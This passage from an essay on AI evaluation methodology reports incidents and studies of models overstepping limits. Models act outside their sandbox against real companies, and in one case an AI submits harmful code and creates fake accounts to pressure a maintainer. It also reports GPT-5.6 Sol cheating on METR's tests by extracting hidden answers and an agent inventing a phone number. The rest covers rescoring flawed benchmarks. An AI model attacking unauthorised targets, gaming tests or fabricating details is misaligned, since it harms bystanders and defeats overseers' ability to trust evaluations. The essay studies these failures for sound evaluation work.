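In Anthropic's experiments with the research model, the effect was the opposite, and belief in a simulation made harmful behaviour more likely. The researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in 5.5% of these replays. It never backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, and it always did when the statement said that the situation was real.

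The two results are compatible because a model has a reason to be honest if it thinks it is in an honesty test, and a reason to hack if it thinks it is in a hacking contest. Evaluators therefore need to know what the model thinks the test is for, and can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

A model's belief can change without any visible effect on its behaviour, as happened with Mythos 5. In some replays, Anthropic's researchers added evidence that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whether researchers added evidence of a real network, evidence of a fake one, or no evidence.

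The model mostly stopped only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live and on the public internet. It then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Perhaps any remaining doubt that the system was live was enough for the model to continue. If so, the 88% figure greatly exaggerates how close it was to stopping.

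Part of what looked like Mythos 5's belief about the environment may have been a tendency to continue with what it was already doing. A reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

### What the incidents show about the models' tendencies

If an instructor tells a pilot that a real aircraft is a simulator and the pilot crashes it, the crash is poor evidence that the pilot would wreck an aircraft on purpose. It is better evidence of carelessness, especially if the pilot had felt the wheels leave the ground. The case against Mythos 5 is similar. Anthropic gave the model false information, which is a real excuse, but the model met many signs that the information was wrong and never tested them systematically. The incident is evidence that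 the model can be reckless when its instructions give it reason to think no harm is possible. It is much weaker evidence that the model would knowingly attack a real company.

Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation because the model did recognise that the company was real. It seems to have wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

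In July, Anthropic pointed out that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. It called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because the research model backed off in so few replays that its good conduct in the original run may have been luck.

The incidents also can't show how often models behave like this. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, but a model could attack a real system only in runs where it came across one. In every exercise, the models were also told to break into something, which few ordinary users ask them to do.

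Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models under controlled conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. The drop is encouraging, but the experiment can't show what the newer models would do if they mistook a real network for a simulation.

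### GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation

AISI (2026) reports an incident of its own in July 2026, when it was comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs in total. Some of the models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, AISI says, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

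AISI then built a test for this behaviour in which nothing could reach a real person, and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

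In the simulation Souly and colleagues describe, each scenario gave the agent a hard hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Most runs began with a summary of that earlier work, so the agent joined the task partway through. Whenever the agent entered a command, another language model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, made up the result. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off.

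The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use, because a model wrote the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour, and safeguards would probably block much of it in ordinary use. The figure also depends on the agent's skill. Many runs ended while the agent was still struggling to open an account on a simulated website, so a more willing but less able model could have scored lower, and the rate might have been higher if the runs had lasted longer.

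The researchers had improved the simulation after early versions aroused suspicion. They gave the simulating model tools for details it got wrong, such as file fingerprints, and a list of its common mistakes. They also told it to check whether the agent had noticed an inaccuracy. If so, the simulating model could rewind the run and produce a better response. Rewinding works better on an agent than on a reactor operator because the agent keeps no record of the deleted turns. But the simulating model could correct only the inaccuracies it caught, and an agent can become suspicious without mentioning it.

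Souly and colleagues name simulation awareness as the main potential limitation of their results. GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether parts of its environment were real, sometimes identified genuine errors, and sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking. It seems to have done this more than the earlier models, so awareness may explain part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3%, though the researchers can't say how much. If it does, the result overstates the difference in how the models would treat real targets.

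They still give three reasons for concern. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the errors it claimed to have found didn't exist, which suggests that its claim to be in a simulation may have been an excuse. And attacking anything outside the permitted list breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real. The last reason is the strongest, but it is evidence about obedience and doesn't show what the model would do if it were sure that people would get hurt.

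In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early tests, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and it always received the stock message about using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs. A human operator might have refused, so these runs probably overstate the danger in supervised work. They are a better guide to the danger when agents are left to work alone, because those agents may get the same automatic message.

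The researchers also added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The sentence did not make the simulation more convincing, so the agent believing it was in a simulation can't have been enough on its own to produce most of these attacks, and unclear limits must have contributed. The four remaining attacks are the most worrying because the instructions had ruled them out.

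OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking, with GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve across a broad set of situations and get worse in one that the set hardly covers. Evaluation awareness could also have contributed to the difference, by making the model more careful in tests that looked like safety checks and less careful in one that looked like a hacking contest. OpenAI cautions in the system card that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

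## Keeping, correcting or discarding results from a defective sandbox

Evaluators often discover a sandbox defect after the agents have finished, when people may already be quoting the score. They can keep the score and disclose the defect, exclude the affected tasks, rescore the saved work, repair the sandbox and rerun the test, report a range, or withdraw the result. Each choice can add its own error, usually because evaluators apply it to only some results.

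### Keeping the result

Keeping a result is sound if the defect couldn't have affected the conclusion, or could only have worked against it. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its tasks in a sandbox where a necessary tool sometimes fails. The result still supports the claim that the agent can do at least 70% of the tasks, but not that it can't do the rest. This matters in safety testing, where the reassuring conclusion is often that a model can't do something dangerous, because a broken tool can lead testers to that conclusion wrongly.

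A disclosure should therefore name the affected tasks and give the likely direction of the error. Readers can't tell from a note that "some tasks had tool errors" whether the score is too high or too low. Even a good note is easily lost when someone copies the score into a comparison table.

### Excluding tasks or rescoring them

Excluding the affected tasks is sound if the evaluators searched for defects as thoroughly among the passes as among the failures. In a hypothetical test, an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. Six of the passes are false because the scorer accepted wrong work, and four of the failures are false because the scorer rejected correct work. The agent therefore did 58 tasks correctly.

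| What the evaluators do | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Exclude the four false fails | 60 ÷ 96 | 62.5% |
| Rescore the four false fails | 64 ÷ 100 | 64% |
| Exclude all ten wrongly scored tasks | 54 ÷ 90 | 60% |
| Rescore all ten | 58 ÷ 100 | 58% |

Reviewing only the fails makes the score less accurate. Excluding all ten tasks still makes the score slightly too high, because those tasks were hard for the agent, which did only four of them correctly.

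Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 defective tasks from the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which nearly doubled the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. In nine of the removed tasks the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two averages imply a rate of about 1.6% on the removed tasks.

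Broken tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a search that looks mainly at failures. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and they instructed the language models doing the automated checks to stop if the agent had passed. They also checked the tasks by hand, and some of the faults are clear, such as a flight with different dates in two records, so much of the rise is probably justified. But an automated search that skips every pass can't find false passes, and τ-bench is known to have those, since it gave credit to an agent that returned empty responses.

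The corrected score also depends on who does the audit. Researchers at Amazon had separately flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks, 20 of which were on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The language model GPT-5 flagged 35. Discarding the flagged tasks would leave 26 under Amazon's audit and 15 under GPT-5's. When audits disagree this much, evaluators should publish the corrected score for each list.

Rescoring avoids losing tasks. It works if the defect was in the scorer, the agent didn't react to the scores during the run, and the log contains the finished work. For example, Kirgis and colleagues report that CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and so understated the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 17%. Anyone who kept the submitted numbers could compare them with a wider range. Rescoring can't correct a run in which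 a simulated customer gave the wrong booking number, because the agent would have acted differently with the right one.

The new scoring rule should come from the task, because an evaluator who widens the accepted range until a favoured agent's answers fit is choosing the result. The rule should apply to every saved attempt, including the passes. If a language model does the rescoring, somebody has to check its verdicts too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing them with human verdicts on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

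### Repairing the sandbox or withdrawing the result

If the defect changed what the agent did, the evaluators need to fix the defect and run the agent again. They should rerun every task the defect could have affected, whether the agent passed or failed. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each task. Rerunning only the tasks it failed would raise its score from about 50% to about 75%, even if the fix did nothing.

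The model may also have changed in the meantime. Companies that run models for customers can change how they run them, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which can affect its abilities. The International Network advises evaluators to try a small sample first and investigate any large departure from published scores. It also advises them to adjust their set-up on tasks other than those they report, and calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. Repairs carry a similar risk, because evaluators may stop looking for bugs once the score seems about right.

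A repaired benchmark is a new test, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones until someone reruns the earlier models on it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that many defects appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut. A benchmark may therefore need repair just when people want to compare the newest model with its predecessors. Version numbers at least let readers see which scores can be compared.

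Withdrawal makes sense if nobody can tell which results the defect affected, or if too few sound tasks remain. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI stopped recommending it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

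Withdrawing a test removes a misleading score, but people will then rely on its replacement, which may also be faulty, as SWE-Bench Pro was. Developers could also bias the record by withdrawing faulty tests on which their models score badly while keeping equally faulty ones on which they score well.

### Calculating a range

Evaluators can work out how wrong a score could be without knowing which passes are false. The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3% of 731 tasks, or 587 passes. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would leave about 512 sound tasks and 219 broken ones. The size of the error depends on how many of the sound tasks the agent solved.

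- If the scorer counted every broken task as solved, 219 of the passes came from broken tasks and 368 from sound ones. The agent solved 368 of 512, or 72%.
- If as few broken tasks as possible counted as solved, the agent solved all 512 sound tasks and 75 broken ones. Its score on the sound tasks was 100%.

If *s* is the score and *b* is the broken share of the benchmark, the range runs from (*s* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*) to *s* ÷ (1 − *b*). A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

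Neither end of the range is likely. The lower end requires the agent to have passed every broken task, including those whose tests reject correct work. The middle isn't a best estimate either, because the calculation doesn't use information about which tasks the agent passed.

The lower end of the range is similar for both counts of broken tasks, at 73% with the 200 that the AI-assisted review found and 70% with the 249 that the engineers found. The engineers examined only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and "not broken" was not the most common label for any of them. The filter may have been very accurate, or seeing only suspicious tasks may have made the reviewers more likely to find fault. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped to separate these explanations. If some of the 512 "sound" tasks are also broken, the range should extend lower.

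Even wide ranges can sometimes show that one agent is better than another. The earlier best score of 23.3% gives a range from 0% to 33%, which doesn't overlap with the range for the later best score, so the best agents improved by at least 38 percentage points on the sound tasks. But an agent that scored 75% would have a range from 64% to 100%, so these ranges can't show that the agent that scored 80.3% is better.

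A list of the tasks that the agent passed would replace the range with a single figure, without anyone having to read logs. For example, if 150 of its passes were on broken tasks, it solved 437 of the 512 sound ones, or 85%. Logs help determine whether the agent deserved its passes and fails. They can show that an agent wrote a working repair but failed an overly strict test, or that it left out half of a feature but passed a lenient one. They can also show that it copied the solution to a sound task.

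The 85% covers only the sound tasks. Someone might instead want to know how the agent would have scored on all 731 tasks if every one had worked properly. The agent solved 437 and the 219 broken ones are undecided, so that score lies between 60% and 90%. If reviewers read the logs and found correct work on 160 of the 219, it would be 82%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. In this example, the agent scores 85% on the sound tasks and 82% on all 731.

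Some results from broken tasks can't be settled from the logs. If a misleading instruction led the agent to work on the wrong feature, the log contains no attempt at the right one, and only a rerun with a corrected instruction would show whether the agent could have built it.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had to score runs in which the agent itself had exploited defects in the sandbox (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the scorer's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed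 the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each row assumes something different about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting the runs as failures assumes it could not do the tasks honestly, though a model that can do a task may still take a shortcut. Counting them as successes assumes it would have completed the tasks, which it may not have been able to do. Leaving them out assumes they resembled the other runs, and it also left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

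METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours isn't a firm minimum, because undetected cheating counts as success in every row. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different set of spoiled runs from the same model.

METR published all three figures, showing that the scoring rule alone can change the estimate by a factor of more than 20. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on the model's developer than a working measurement would have. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a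 result.

The runs that spoiled the capability measurement are direct evidence that the model tends to cheat when a test allows it. Evaluators who exclude such runs when calculating capability should keep them for calculating this propensity.

### What carries over from reactors and aircraft

Nuclear and aviation examiners get a list of known faults before a test, and AI evaluators could too. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public registry of known problems with each benchmark, because the findings are scattered across papers, blog posts and social media. Automated audits could help fill the registry cheaply, but Tu and colleagues warn that their tool's confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, and they want experts to judge each finding.

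Unlike an aircraft's fault log, a public registry of sandbox defects could help the system being tested exploit them. An agent with internet access might find the registry during a test, or a developer might train a model on it. The registry could list the affected tasks and the direction of the error, with the details of an exploit available only to evaluators.

The FAA's rule against manoeuvres that need a broken part should be easier to apply to sandboxes than to check rides, because most benchmarks give an agent a fresh environment for each task, so a problem in one task doesn't affect the agent in the next. Evaluators would have to exclude every task that uses the faulty part, which for a slow network or a bad scorer could be the whole benchmark. They would also have to choose those tasks before seeing the results, or they would repeat the mistake of excluding only inconvenient failures.

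Nuclear examiners run each scenario before using it. The nearest AI practice is to confirm that a task's reference solution passes. This check has the same weakness as a validator who knows that a leak is coming, because the reference solution never tries another correct method. Real attempts can expose more defects. One model tested by Tu and colleagues found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench from the task files alone, and 11 when it also had an agent's program and its results. On their other benchmark, the extra material gave mixed results.

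In *Smith*, the NRC's licensing board objected to a departure from the validated scenario. AI evaluators can guard against shifting criteria by preregistering their experiments, which means writing down and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. Rigid preregistration would fail as soon as an agent found an exploit that nobody had imagined. It is more practical to decide in advance how to score a whole class of events, as METR does with cheating, and to publish the result under the original rule alongside the result under any later rule.

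AI evaluators have two large advantages over the regulators. They can record everything the agent reads and does, whereas the NRC forbids recordings of operating tests. They can also restart an agent with no memory of the earlier attempt, so they can run it fifty times with the defect and fifty times without it to measure whether the defect changed the agent's conduct.

The disadvantages are also large. NIST defines cheating in AI evaluations as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. A defective sandbox may let an agent read the answers or alter the scorer, whereas a pilot who notices that the simulator stutters before each malfunction gets only a hint. Stronger agents can get false passes from a defect that weaker ones never noticed, so an audit may go out of date with each new model.

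Many sandboxes also have no specific reference system. Unlike a reactor simulator, a coding benchmark often represents software engineering at no particular company, so nobody can say whether a ten-minute time limit is a defect. To apply the regulators' methods, evaluators would first have to specify which real work the sandbox represents.

### What current standards ask for

The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, recommends that evaluators document each problem, consider whether to rerun the affected parts, and record what they did about it. It also asks for full logs, a description of known limitations, and a report of any sign that the model recognised the test. The guide is advisory and leaves the choice of remedy to the evaluator. It does not cover tests of agents or propensities, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. It also does not cover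 how to interpret results, including what a defective result still supports.

NIST has published drafts on related subjects. When it announced one of them, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices in that draft as voluntary. In separate work on cheating, NIST suggests that evaluators review transcripts with the help of AI tools, and calls on them to standardise their methods. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 6 October, offers a four-stage method for designing assessments, which organisations can apply as needed.

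The closest thing to a requirement is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the score reflects the ability in question, and external validity that the result holds outside the test. A company that knows its scorer rejects correct work would struggle to claim internal validity. But the requirement is too general to settle whether the company should exclude the affected tasks, rescore them or start again.

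### Testing agents outside the sandbox

Kapoor and colleagues propose adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually with real services and users. The evaluators set only one task or a few, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read its logs closely instead of calculating a score. Some examples fit this description only partly. Anthropic's test of whether agents could write a compiler, for instance, took place in a sandbox.

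In the researchers' own trial, an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent made a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, but only one of these interventions reflected a weakness of the agent, which had lost track of where its login details were. The others were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' requirement that they approve the release, and a scaffold crash.

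Such help can prevent false failures, because a benchmark might have counted Apple's block on automated clicks against the agent, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that treating the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. That choice seems fair for a claim about the model alone, but not for one about the model and scaffold together.

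Real institutions can also score leniently. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, its store pictures had obvious formatting errors, and the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. Approval is therefore good evidence that the agent can get a simple app published, but poor evidence that it can make a good one or fill in a form honestly.

The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Few evaluators could afford hundreds of such tests, and with only a few runs, the differences between one agent's attempts may be larger than the differences between agents. An exact repeat may be impossible, because Apple can change its process and later agents can read about the earlier trial online. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly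 rank models.

Evaluators who test agents on real systems also give up control over the consequences. In AI Village, an earlier project, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a second AI system watch for trouble while the agent works. Even close monitoring would be a weak justification for using strangers' real computers to test whether an agent attacks them.

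An agent tested in the real world may also know that it is being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent so, which was reasonable because publishing an app shows that the agent can do it, whatever it believes. But they also told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the phone number. The incident is therefore uncertain evidence of how often the agent would invent details for an ordinary user.

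One success shows that an agent can do a task but not how reliably, because an agent that succeeds only once in ten attempts could get lucky in a single trial. Open-world trials are therefore most useful for checking a claim that agents can't do something. If agents fail a task in a sandbox and one of them then does the same task in the real system without help on the part that matters, the claim is wrong, and the evaluators should look for a defect in the sandbox. A single failure in the real world is much weaker evidence against a sandbox pass, unless the logs show that the agent failed from lack of skill rather than bad luck.
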